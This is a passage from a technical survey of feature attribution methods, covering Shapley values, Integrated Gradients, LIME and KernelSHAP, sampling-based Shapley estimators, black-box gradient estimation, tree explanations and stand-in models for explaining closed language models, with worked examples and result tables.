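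The lender's approval probability is a less symmetrical case. Changing income from its baseline value to the applicant's adds 0.25 to the probability if done before debt is changed and 0.61 if done after, so income's Shapley value is the average, 0.43. Debt's is −0.28. The two values sum to 0.15, the difference between the applicant's probability of 0.88 and the baseline's 0.73.

For a given value function, Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy four axioms: completeness (called efficiency in game theory), dummy, additivity (linearity for a plain sum) and symmetry. IG satisfies similar axioms, but they apply to the model instead of the value function, which changes what symmetry requires. In the product example, x1 · x2², the two inputs have identical effects in every on–off combination, so their Shapley values must be equal. IG's symmetry axiom does not apply to them, because swapping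 x1 and x2 changes the function, and IG can give them 1/3 and 2/3.

Shapley values with a fixed baseline depend only on the outputs at the hybrid inputs, so they would be the same for x1 · x2 and for x1 · x2¹⁰⁰. This is a drawback if the user cares how the model behaves between those inputs. An advantage is that the scores stay the same if someone re-expresses a feature, for example by replacing income with its logarithm, provided that the input and the baseline change with it. IG's scores can change when a feature is re-expressed. For example, if the model received u = x2² as its feature, the product example would become x1 · u, and IG would give (1/2, 1/2).

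### LIME and KernelSHAP as regressions

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks for a simple formula that predicts the model's outputs on altered inputs. In its basic form it draws masks, queries the model on the corresponding hybrids, and fits a linear function of the mask by weighted least squares. It chooses b0, …, bd to minimise

Σ π(S) · [ b0 + (sum of bᵢ over the features in S) − v(S) ]² + Ω(b),

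where the first sum runs over the masks. The weight π(S) says how much each mask counts, and Ω is an optional penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. The coefficients b1, …, bd are the scores.

With no penalty and equal weights on all four masks of the product example, least squares gives b1 = b2 = 1/2 and b0 = −1/4. The fitted outputs are −1/4 with nothing on, 1/4 with one feature on and 3/4 with both, so each differs from the true output by 1/4. No linear formula does better, because the two features act jointly. For the saturating example, the scores are also (1/2, 1/2), with b0 = 1/4. In general, unweighted and unpenalised LIME over all masks gives the Banzhaf values, so its scores need not satisfy completeness.

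LIME normally gives more weight to altered inputs that resemble the original. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, write this weight as proportional to exp(−distance / σ²), where the user sets the width σ. If the distance is the number of features switched off, each one multiplies the weight by a = exp(−1/σ²). The regression then gives each feature a coefficient of 1/(1 + a) in the product example and a/(1 + a) in the saturating example.

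| a | Product: score of each feature | Saturating: score of each feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (all masks equal) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 |

At the bottom of the table, LIME is equivalent to leave-one-out. The kernel width therefore changes what the score measures, although it may look like a technical setting. In the saturating example, a LIME score of 0.09 could lead a reader to dismiss a feature that produces the whole output when the other feature is off.

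KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the same regression with weights that yield Shapley values. A mask with s features on has the weight

w(s) = 1 / [ (d choose s) · s · (d − s) ],

where (d choose s) is the number of masks with s features on. With 20 features, a mask with a single feature on has a weight of 1/380, while a mask with ten on has a weight of about one in 18 million. The formula would divide by zero for s = 0 and s = d. The regression therefore has to match those two outputs exactly, which means that b0 = v(∅) and that the scores sum to v(D) − v(∅). For the product example, this leaves the task of minimising b1² + b2² subject to b1 + b2 = 1, and the solution is (1/2, 1/2). With two features, unweighted LIME gives the same scores. With three, the methods diverge: for x1 · x2 · x3, KernelSHAP gives each feature 1/3, while unweighted LIME gives 1/4.

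### Five answers about the same prediction

| Method | Product example | Saturating example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | How fast does the output change if this feature changes slightly? |
| Integrated Gradients | (1/3, 2/3) | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does this feature add while all features move together, in a straight line, from the baseline to the input? |
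| Leave-one-out | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | How much does the output drop if only this feature returns to the baseline? |
| Shapley value | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does switching this feature on add, averaged over all orders? |
| Unweighted LIME | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does this feature count in the linear formula that best fits all on–off combinations? |

These scores are all computed correctly, and they differ for the product example only because they are answers to different questions. A user who wants to know whether the prediction would stay the same without one measurement should use leave-one-out, and (1, 1) is the right answer. A user who has to divide a total among the features needs a method that satisfies completeness, such as Shapley values or IG. The gradient suits a user who can adjust the features only a little. A user with a definite question can often rule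 out most of the methods without considering axioms, so Sarpong and Commey may be too pessimistic when they argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

Shapley values and unweighted LIME give the two examples identical scores, although one model needs both features and the other needs only one. Some of the methods that Covert and colleagues collected can distinguish the examples because they return a set of features instead of scores, such as the smallest set that keeps the output at or above a threshold. For a threshold of 1, that set is {x1, x2} in the product example and either {x1} or {x2} in the saturating one.

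### The cost of exact scores

Computing Shapley values directly for d features takes 2^d queries, one for every subset of features. This is about a million queries for d = 20 and a billion for d = 30. If each query to a language model took one second, an exact explanation over 20 sentences would take about twelve days. Programs such as TreeSHAP compute exact values quickly for decision trees, but they need access to the tree's structure. Users with other models, or without that access, have to estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

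The most direct way to estimate Shapley values is to draw random orders of the features, switch the features on one at a time in each order, and average each feature's effects. The error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. Interactions between features increase the error. Suppose a model multiplies 20 features, all equal to 1, and the baseline is zero. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/20, or 0.05, but in any single order the last feature gets 1 and the others get 0. After 100 orders, which take about 1,900 queries, the typical error of a score is 0.022, nearly half the true value.

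A completeness check cannot detect this kind of error, because the effects within each order always sum to v(D) − v(∅), and KernelSHAP forces its scores to have that sum however few masks it uses. For IG, by contrast, a wrong sum shows that the user took too few steps. Users of sampled Shapley values can instead repeat the calculation with new random masks and see how much the scores change.

Regression makes better use of each query because every output in KernelSHAP informs the scores of all features, while an output in direct sampling informs at most two. KernelSHAP draws masks in proportion to its regression weights, a choice that Musco and Witter describe as a heuristic. With 20 features, it draws about five times as many masks with one feature on as masks with ten on.

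*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaced the heuristic with leverage scores, which measure how much each data point matters to a regression. For this regression, a mask of size s has a leverage score of 1 / (d choose s). So the program picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, then a random mask of that size.

Musco and Witter proved that a number of queries proportional to d · log d + d/ε is enough, with a fixed high probability, to bring the regression's squared error to within a factor of 1 + ε of the best possible. The squared error of the scores themselves is bounded by ε · γ times their squared length. Because γ grows as the best linear formula fits the outputs less well, this guarantee is weaker for models with strong interactions. They also note that guaranteeing accuracy relative to the true scores in every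 case is NP-hard, which puts it out of reach for practical purposes. For example, if a model's output is nonzero for just one combination in a million, a few thousand random masks would probably miss it.

In tests on eight datasets, Leverage SHAP had on average about half the squared error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. On a dataset about US communities, with ten queries per feature, the median error was about 30% of the length of the score vector for basic KernelSHAP, 13% for the optimised version and 10% for Leverage SHAP. These tests used tree ensembles, for which the true Shapley values are available.

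### Why opposite masks help

Much of the gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling. Whenever the program draws a mask, it also queries the opposite mask, with every switch reversed. In Musco and Witter's experiments, pairing cut the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size. Researchers used paired sampling for years before anyone could explain why it worked so well.

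Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, give the reason. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

v_odd(S) = [ v(S) − v(D without S) ] / 2, and v_even(S) = [ v(S) + v(D without S) ] / 2.

Reversing every switch flips the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. To see this, suppose adding feature i to the set S raises the even part by c. The mirror-image step adds i to the set of all other features not in S. It moves between the same two values of the even part in the opposite direction, so it lowers the even part by c. The Shapley formula gives both steps the same weight, so the two changes cancel. Pairing lets the regression separate the two parts, so the even part no longer adds noise to the estimate.

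This also explains why the product and saturating examples get the same Shapley values. In both, the odd part is −1/2 with no features on, 0 with one on and 1/2 with both on. The examples differ only in their even parts, which reflect whether both features are needed or either one is enough. More queries would make the estimates more accurate, but the scores still wouldn't show that difference.

### Estimators that fit interactions

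Most of the 2025 and 2026 estimators replace KernelSHAP's linear formula with a richer one, fit it to the sampled outputs, and compute the fitted formula's Shapley values exactly. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) adds products of switches to the linear formula. If z1 and z2 are the two switches, each 0 or 1, the product example is z1 · z2 and the saturating example is z1 + z2 − z1 · z2. Each feature's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every product that includes it. This gives each feature 1/2 in the product example and 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in the saturating example.

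The PolySHAP paper proves that if the masks are already in pairs, adding all the products of two switches to KernelSHAP's fit leaves the scores exactly the same. Products of three switches do help, but 101 features have 166,650 of them, far more than the experiments' limit of 20,000 queries. With 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a small number of these products, and the gains were modest.

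OddSHAP, the method in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, includes only some of the terms. It first fits an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled outputs and uses it to find the largest interactions in the odd part. It then runs a regression with only those interactions and the single features, allowing one term for every ten queries. With fewer than ten queries per feature, it returns the Shapley values of the tree ensemble, which are not guaranteed to approach the true scores as the number of queries grows.

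The researchers compared 11 estimators at roughly 100 queries per feature. The table shows the mean squared errors of five of them on three tasks. In the first task, the estimators explain a language model's judgement of a film review's sentiment, and in the other two they explain tree ensembles. The outputs have different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column.

| Estimator | Review, 14 tokens, 1,440 queries | Cancer data, 30 features, 2,281 queries | Crime data, 101 features, 11,126 queries |
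|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 0.00062 | 0.00011 | 2.7 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.000077 | 0.000032 | 0.75 |
| RegressionMSR (trees plus a correction) | 0.000031 | 0.00030 | 0.56 |
| OddSHAP | 0.000046 | 0.0000042 | 0.13 |
| FFD-RD (fixed design) | 0.0016 | 0.00000064 | – |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over eight tasks, but no estimator was best on all of them. FFD-RD queries a fixed pattern of masks and assumes that five or more features never interact. It beat OddSHAP on most of the tree ensembles. On the review, it did worse than random orders because interactions among that many features matter in deep networks. Estimators that fit trees also have an advantage when the explained model is made of trees. For a neural network, the language model column is therefore a better guide than the average rank.

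*ShapleyOG* (2026) fits a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of an unknown function, and includes tests with 4,096 and 8,192 queries on tasks with up to 111 features.

These budgets are too small for long documents if every word is a feature. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Focus-LIME*, tested LIME on yes-or-no questions about legal contracts and scientific papers. An example contract in the paper has 6,000 words, so with 1,000 altered copies, the regression has far fewer data points than unknowns. LIME scored 0 for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on a test that deletes the highest-ranked words and measures the effect on the answer.

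Their remedy uses a smaller, cheaper model to find the relevant passages, first paragraphs, then sentences. It then varies only the words in those passages when it queries the large model. For GPT-4o on contracts, this raised the score after deleting 100 words from 0 to 0.75. The smaller model's own word-level explanation scored 0 even with 10,000 altered copies, so the improvement came from narrowing the set of features and not from the extra queries. However, the method can't credit a word outside the chosen passages, even if the large model relied on it. Scoring whole paragraphs or image patches also reduces d, but doesn't show which words or pixels within them mattered.

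### Eight methods as local approximations

Han and colleagues show that eight methods, four that use gradients and four that use only outputs, can all be described as fitting a linear function g to the model f near the input x. In their account, an explainer draws random alterations ξ from a neighbourhood, applies them to x, and chooses the g that minimises the average loss, which measures how far g is from f on the altered inputs. The methods differ in their neighbourhood and loss. The baseline is zero, so multiplying a feature by 0 sets it to its baseline value.

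| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss: what g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | x times a random number that approaches 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | x times a random mask, with exponential weights | Outputs |
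| KernelSHAP | x times a random mask, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one random feature off | Drops in output |

The gradient rows follow because the mean of a collection of vectors is the vector with the smallest average squared distance to them. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the best match to the gradients at many noisy copies of x is their average, which is SmoothGrad. If the explainer differentiates with respect to the multipliers instead of the features, the chain rule multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and the average is IG.

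C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the input instead of switching features off. It uses only the model's outputs, but its scores converge to those of SmoothGrad, a gradient method, as the number of samples grows. Output methods and gradient methods are therefore not entirely separate.

Some of these neighbourhoods are wider than "local" suggests. KernelSHAP gives a mask with one feature on the same weight as a mask with one feature off, so inputs next to the baseline count as much as inputs next to x. IG also takes gradients along the whole path from the baseline to x.

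The framework leaves out methods such as DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, which change how a network passes information backwards. Han and colleagues point out that some of these methods violate implementation invariance, so their scores cannot come from approximating the function alone.

### When an explanation recovers the model

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among the methods. A method passes if, for a model f in the class of simple functions used as explanations, the fitted explanation g equals f under at least one noise distribution of the method's type.

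For linear models with continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For the lender's applicant at (2, 1), the first three methods give (3, −2) and the other five give (6, −2). The pattern also held on 100 test inputs for a linear regression that predicted life expectancy from country data.

The second result is not a failure if the user asked about contributions, because (6, −2) is the right answer to that question. The test is more useful as a warning against reading contributions as weights. Dividing the contributions by the feature values recovers the weights, but only for nonzero features. For an applicant without debt, all five methods give debt a score of 0, so its weight of −2 in the lender's rule can't be recovered from the scores.

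Masks can fail even when the explanation uses the right kind of function. Let f(x) = sin(πx), with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. The output is 0 at both points, so a method that only switches the feature on and off finds no effect, although the output reaches 1 at x = 0.5. The method would also find no effect for sin(2πx) or for a function that is always 0. Han and colleagues conclude that masks suit binary features and additive noise suits continuous ones. For features with several discrete values, they recommend designing a new method, since none of the eight methods is suitable.

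They also criticize LIME on practical grounds. It fits a model to data, but its usual implementations do not hold out any altered inputs to test the fit. An explainer can easily do this, and a poor fit on the held-out inputs would show that the scores describe only the inputs used for fitting.

### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

The framework leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let G be the class of simple functions, and let

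d(f, G) = the smallest worst-case loss, over all inputs, that any function in G achieves.

By the theorem, any explanation g* that is accurate in one neighbourhood has a largest loss of at least d(f, G) in another. The proof uses the input where g* fits worst. The loss there is at least d(f, G), because every function in G has a worst-case loss of at least that much. A line from x to that input is then a neighbourhood in which g* reaches this loss.

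The one-feature function f(x) = min(1, x), for x between 0 and 2, shows the size of the effect. The best straight-line approximation to f has a maximum error of 1/4 over this range, so d(f, G) = 1/4 when the loss is absolute error. An explanation based on the gradient at x = 2 is the flat line g = 1, which is exact for every x above 1 but wrong by 1 at x = 0.

The theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, which may be far from any input the user cares about. It does not apply if f is in G, because d(f, G) is then zero. It does rule out searching for a best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. It also gives one reason why methods disagree about the same prediction in practice.

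Han and colleagues showed the effect on real data with small neural networks. They altered the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. If the ranking is good, the prediction should stay almost unchanged. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The results depended largely on the choice of test, because each group did best on the kind of alteration it uses to build its explanations.

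## What if the model has no usable gradient?

An explainer can lack a usable gradient for four reasons, and they call for different remedies:

- The gradient exists, but the explainer cannot get it. Idé and Abe (2023), in *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution*, describe a building's energy-monitoring system whose parts come from several vendors. The user may own the whole system and still know neither the prediction model nor its training data.
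- The model is piecewise constant. A decision tree, for example, only compares features with thresholds, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists.
- The inputs are discrete. Nothing lies between two words or two job categories, so there is no small change to measure.
- The output is a label or a text, which has no slope.

A closed language model has withheld gradients, discrete inputs and text outputs all at once.

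### Small steps

If inputs and outputs are numbers, the explainer can estimate each partial derivative by changing one feature by a small step h:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x)] / h.

This finite difference takes d + 1 queries for all d features. By Taylor's theorem, its error is about h/2 times the second derivative, so it shrinks in proportion to the step h. For x2 in the product example at (1, 1), where the true slope is 2, a step of 0.1 gives 2.1 and a step of 0.01 gives 2.01. *MAFT* (2024), a method for testing the fairness of black-box models, uses this one-sided form. Stepping both up and down takes 2d queries and cancels the leading error, which gives exactly 2 in the product example.

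Very small steps also fail, because dividing by h magnifies any imprecision in the outputs. Suppose the lender returns approval probabilities rounded to two decimals. For the applicant at (1, 1), the true slope with respect to income is 0.31. A step of 0.01 gives 0, because both probabilities round to 0.88. A step of 0.1 gives 0.3, and a step of 1 gives 0.11, because the probability is almost at its maximum by then. If each output is off by at most η and the second derivative is at most M in size, the error in the estimated slope is at most hM/2 + 2η/h. This bound is smallest at h = 2√(η/M), which is about 0.17 for the lender's rounding. An explainer who does not know M can try several steps and look for a range where the estimate stays steady.

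### Random directions

The explainer can also change all features at once with random noise. Let u be a vector of d independent standard Gaussian numbers, and let

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu)]

be the smoothed model, the average output over noisy copies of x. To find its gradient, write z = x + σu for a noisy copy. Moving x does not change the output f(z) at any given z, only how likely that z is. The derivative of the Gaussian density with respect to x is the density times (z − x)/σ², which equals u/σ. Therefore

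∇f_σ(x) = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ.

The right-hand side is an average of outputs times noise and contains no derivative of f. In practice the explainer draws n directions and computes

(1/n) · Σ [f(x + σuₖ) − f(x)] / σ · uₖ.

Subtracting f(x) leaves the expected result unchanged, because the noise averages to zero, but it makes the estimate much less variable.

Gao and Sener (2022) point out in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* that this estimate is unbiased for the gradient of f_σ but biased for the gradient of f. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) state the same in *ZO-AdaMM* for directions of fixed length, and *ZOIF* (2026) does so for gradients with respect to a language model's parameters. In the product example, smoothing changes the gradient at (1, 1) from (1, 2) to (1 + σ², 2), so the bias is small when the noise is narrow. But if the noise is too narrow, rounding becomes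 a problem again, because halving σ quadruples the squared error that imprecise outputs cause.

The number of features matters more. For a linear function with weights w, one direction contributes (w · u)u. This has mean w and mean squared length (d + 2)|w|², so its expected squared error is (d + 1)|w|². Averaging over n directions gives a relative squared error of (d + 1)/n. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so reducing this error to 0.1 takes about 1.5 million directions, and the estimate is still typically off by a third of the gradient's length. Changing one value at a time would recover the same linear function exactly with 150,529 queries. *A Zeroth-Order Extra-Gradient Method for Black-Box Constrained Optimization* (2025) also gives a better variance bound for one-at-a-time differences than for random directions when steps are small. Random directions are therefore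 a poor way to estimate the plain gradient, and in explanation they are mainly used to estimate the smoothed gradient.

Gao and Sener reduce the error slightly, to (d − 1)/n, by replacing each Gaussian number with a random sign. They also try shrinking the Gaussian noise, which reduces the error to (d + 1)/(n + d + 1). But for a linear function, shrinking the noise only multiplies the whole estimate by a constant, so it cannot improve a ranking of features.

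### Regression on noise

LIME-style regression on Gaussian noise arrives at the same smoothed gradient. Suppose the explainer fits b + w · (z − x) to the outputs at the noisy copies by least squares. At the best fit, the remaining error is uncorrelated with the noise:

E[(f(x + σu) − b − σw · u) · σu] = 0.

The components of u are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, so this reduces to E[f(x + σu) · σu] = σ²w, and

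w = E[f(x + σu) · u] / σ = ∇f_σ(x).

If the model's output has no jumps, SmoothGrad's exact average is also the gradient of the smoothed model, so SmoothGrad and the regression agree in expectation. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) gave a proof of this equivalence in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, but it assumes only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere, which is too weak. A step function meets that condition, yet SmoothGrad gives zero for it and the regression does not. Sarpong and Commey note that averaging absolute gradients, as many image maps do, also breaks the link to the smoothed model.

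The two methods differ when the sample is finite. Agarwal and colleagues compared them on small networks with 2 to 15 input features and found that the explanations were nearly identical after about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the theoretical bounds require. SmoothGrad converged faster, as expected, since each of its samples supplies a whole gradient instead of one number. Agarwal and colleagues also showed that wider noise limits how fast an explanation can change as the input changes.

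Regression software often adds a penalty λ on squared weights, which can distort comparisons between noise widths σ. Agarwal and colleagues derive that the penalty multiplies every slope by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 0.01, it halves the slopes at σ = 0.1 but reduces them by only 1% at σ = 1.

### A model that jumps

A function of one feature jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.3, the input is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The feature is responsible for the whole rise in output, but the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so Integrated Gradients (IG) adds up zeros along the line from the baseline to the input and returns 0 instead of 1. Smoothing the function with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ gives it a nonzero slope. The smoothed output is Φ((x − 0.3)/σ), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below s.

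| Noise width σ | Slope of the smoothed model at 0.5 | IG on the smoothed model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same model, but the slope peaks when the width equals the distance to the jump and falls off on either side. The slope therefore depends on both the model and the width, and it means little unless the explainer reports the width. Sometimes the user's question determines which width to use. For example, if a measurement is accurate only to about 0.1, setting σ = 0.1 gives the slope of the expected output under that uncertainty.

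For IG, narrow noise brings the total close to the true difference of 1 but makes it harder to compute. With σ = 0.01, the slope along the path is a tall spike around 0.3. Ten evenly spaced points give a sum of 2.0 if they lie at the ends of the intervals and 0.18 if they lie in the middle. Estimating the slopes from outputs adds sampling error. At σ = 0.1, only about 2% of the noisy copies of 0.5 fall below the jump, and the rest give no information about it. With 100 queries, the estimated slope has a typical error of 0.36, against a true value of 0.54.

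### IG without gradients

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) combines the smoothed gradient with IG's path. For each query, its method, GEEX, picks a random point on the line from the baseline to the input, adds Gaussian noise, and records the model's output. It multiplies that output by the noise, divides by σ², averages over all queries, and multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature from the baseline. Every query uses a different point on the line, so there is no need to choose a number of queries per point. GEEX also uses noise in opposite pairs, which reduces the variance, much as opposite masks do for Shapley values.

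Cai and Wunder gave each black-box method 5,000 queries per explanation. They then deleted pixels ordered by score and measured the average share of the class's output that was lost, so higher numbers are better. The first three columns replace deleted pixels with the baseline, and the last replaces them with random values.

| Method | Digits | Clothing | Photographs | Photographs, random values |
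|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG (true gradients) | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| SmoothGrad (true gradients) | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| Estimated gradient alone | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX did best among the black-box methods throughout and slightly better than IG on the small images, which have 784 pixels each. The photographs have 268,203 values each. For a linear function with that many inputs, an estimate from 5,000 independent directions would have an error about seven times as long as the gradient. Cai and Wunder therefore blurred the perturbations so that neighbouring pixels changed together. They acknowledge that this violates the independence the estimator assumes and trades correctness for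 usefulness. GEEX still fell behind IG on the photographs, though its score approached IG's as the number of queries grew.

Cai and Wunder also state that, with enough queries, GEEX's scores sum to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. With noise of fixed width, the scores instead sum to the difference in the smoothed model's output. They used σ = 1 for the small images and 0.3 for the photographs. For the step function above, these widths would give totals of 0.20 and 0.59 instead of 1, however many queries the explainer made.

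### Decision trees

An explainer with access to the tree itself does not need noise. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for trees. It works down each tree and records what share of the feature subsets of each size would reach each leaf, so it does not have to list all 2^d subsets of the d features. It explained a prediction by 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds.

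TreeSHAP needs every threshold and leaf value, and the number of training examples that reached each node. A customer who sees only the model's scores has none of these. The counts also determine what "absent" means, because the algorithm follows both branches when a feature is absent and weights them in proportion. If 60% of the training examples lay above the jump in the step function, the average output would be 0.6 and the feature's score would be 0.4, compared with 1 for a baseline of 0.

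An earlier shortcut by Saabas follows only the branches that the input takes and credits the feature at each split with the change in the average output. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate its flaws with a tree that predicts a disease risk of 80 for people with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, with an average of 20. If the tree splits on fever first, the average rises from 20 to 40 and then to 80, so the shortcut gives fever 20 and cough 40. Shapley values give each 30. A second tree adds 10 to the risk of everyone with a cough and splits on cough first. Cough is more important in this tree, but its score under the shortcut falls from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

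Without access to the tree, the explainer can either switch features on and off or smooth the model, but smoothed IG can give different attributions when a feature is recorded on a nonlinear scale, even if the tree's decisions stay the same. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x1 > 0.3 and x2 > 0.6, and 0 otherwise, with the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Both features rise together along the straight line, and the output jumps when x2 passes 0.6, so smoothed IG with narrow noise gives x2 all the credit. If x1 is recorded as its cube root, its threshold moves to 0.67, and x1 gets all the credit instead. The Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2) in both cases.

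Smoothing the tree itself is more useful for finding a change that would reverse a decision. Lučić (2022), in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models*, describes FOCUS, which replaces a tree ensemble with a differentiable approximation and follows its gradients to such a change. In its tests, FOCUS found a change for every instance, and these changes were smaller than those found by earlier methods. It requires access to the trees. A steep S-shaped curve, for example, can approximate a threshold, and its steepness plays the same role as the noise width. The user should run the original trees on the changed input, because the approximation may place the boundary slightly elsewhere.

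### When only a label comes back

Averaging can also turn labels into numbers. If the lender reports only "approve" or "decline", the share of approvals among noisy copies of an applicant is a smooth function of income and debt. Its gradient points in the same direction as the hidden score's gradient, (3, −2). Its length depends on the noise and not on the scale of the score, which can't be recovered from labels. The noise must also be wide enough for some copies to cross the decision boundary. For the applicant at (1, 1), the lender declines about 13% of the copies when σ = 0.5, but fewer than one in 60 million when σ = 0.1.

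Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used a related idea for classifiers that return only labels. They place a Gaussian bump on each data point that the classifier has labelled. They then estimate the probability of a class at x as the share of the total bump height at x that comes from points with that label. The gradient of this estimate serves as the explanation. They choose the bump width so that the smooth classifier disagrees with the original on as few points as possible.

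They tried it on a classifier that separates one iris species, versicolor, from two others by a vote of the four nearest flowers. The gradients showed that *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than versicolor and *Iris virginica* has larger ones, which a single importance score for petal size would hide. However, matching the classifier's labels is a weak test of the estimated slopes, because two smooth classifiers can have the same boundary while their probabilities rise towards it at very different rates. The explanation is also zero wherever the estimated probability is flat.

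### Words and categories

A slope computed by numbering the job categories 1, 2 and 3 would depend on the arbitrary order. It is better to vary the probability qᵢ that each feature i takes its value from the input rather than from the baseline. Let F(q1, …, qd) be the model's average output when these choices are made independently. F is smooth even if the model is a tree and the features are words, and an explainer can estimate F and its slopes from outputs alone.

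Applying IG to F along the straight line from all probabilities at 0 to all at 1 gives the Shapley values. Suppose each feature switches on at a random time between 0 and 1. At time t, each of the other features is on with probability t, so the slope of F with respect to qᵢ is the average effect of switching on feature i. Averaging this slope over t therefore averages the effect over all orders in which the features can switch on. In the product example F = q1 · q2, the slope with respect to q1 is q2, which averages 1/2 along the line, so the first feature's Shapley value is 1/2.

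*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025) also moves the path out of the input space, into what the paper calls a proxy space, so that the method works for any type of input, including a mix of incomes and job categories, without special treatment. It estimates gradients along this path, and its scores are unbiased estimates of Shapley values. Like other Shapley values, though, the scores don't depend on the model's outputs at incomes between the baseline's and the applicant's.

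### Stand-ins for closed language models

For a language model that returns only text, the explainer can query another model instead. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) call the closed model once and keep its answer. They then remove parts of the prompt and use a smaller open model to compute the probability of that answer under each altered prompt. A LIME-style weighted regression turns these probabilities into scores for words or sentences. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model and the noise from comparing newly generated texts.

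Picov and Goru tested the method on 50 exam questions, with GPT-4o mini as the closed model and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the stand-in. People had marked the five words they considered most influential in each question. The stand-in's scores matched the marked words better than did the scores from gSMILE, a method that queries the closed model. The stand-in's F1 score (a combined measure of hits and false alarms) was 0.51, against 0.37 for gSMILE. On another measure, in which 0.5 means chance, the stand-in scored 0.56 and gSMILE 0.43. But GPT-4o mini may not have relied on the words people marked, so the test measures plausibility more than faithfulness.

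Other stand-ins learn from the target's behaviour. Rezaee and colleagues tested their stand-in with GPT-4o mini and two open models treated as closed. *ProxySPEX* fits decision trees to a language model's outputs on masked prompts and uses the trees to identify important interactions.

A stand-in's explanation applies to the target only if the two models match on the altered inputs that the explanation uses, not just on the original prompt. The saturating example matches the product example at both the input and the baseline, yet its leave-one-out scores are (0, 0) instead of (1, 1). If the two models' outputs differ by at most ε on every altered input, then their leave-one-out scores and Shapley values differ by at most 2ε, because each is a difference of two outputs or an average of such differences. A constant gap between the models has no effect because it cancels. Each component of the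 smoothed gradient differs by at most about 0.8 · ε/σ. Plain gradients have no such bound, since two functions with nearly equal outputs can have very different slopes. An open stand-in's gradients can be computed, but they are therefore weaker evidence about the closed model than the stand-in's outputs are.

An explainer can test the match by sending a random sample of the altered prompts to both models and comparing how much the probability of the answer changes. With a text-only interface, estimating each probability takes about 1,000 calls, so even 20 altered prompts require about 20,000. A close match would still show only that the models behave similarly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) also examines mechanism, by testing whether internal features found in an open model influence closed ones.

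## What if the altered inputs do not resemble the data?

Explanation methods mostly query a model on inputs it would never receive in use. Masking leaves only fragments of a sentence, KernelSHAP replaces one applicant's debt with another's, and Integrated Gradients (IG) with a black baseline computes gradients at a series of darkened versions of a photograph. Realistic inputs usually occupy a small region of the input space, called the data manifold. Many altered inputs are off-manifold, meaning they lie outside this region.

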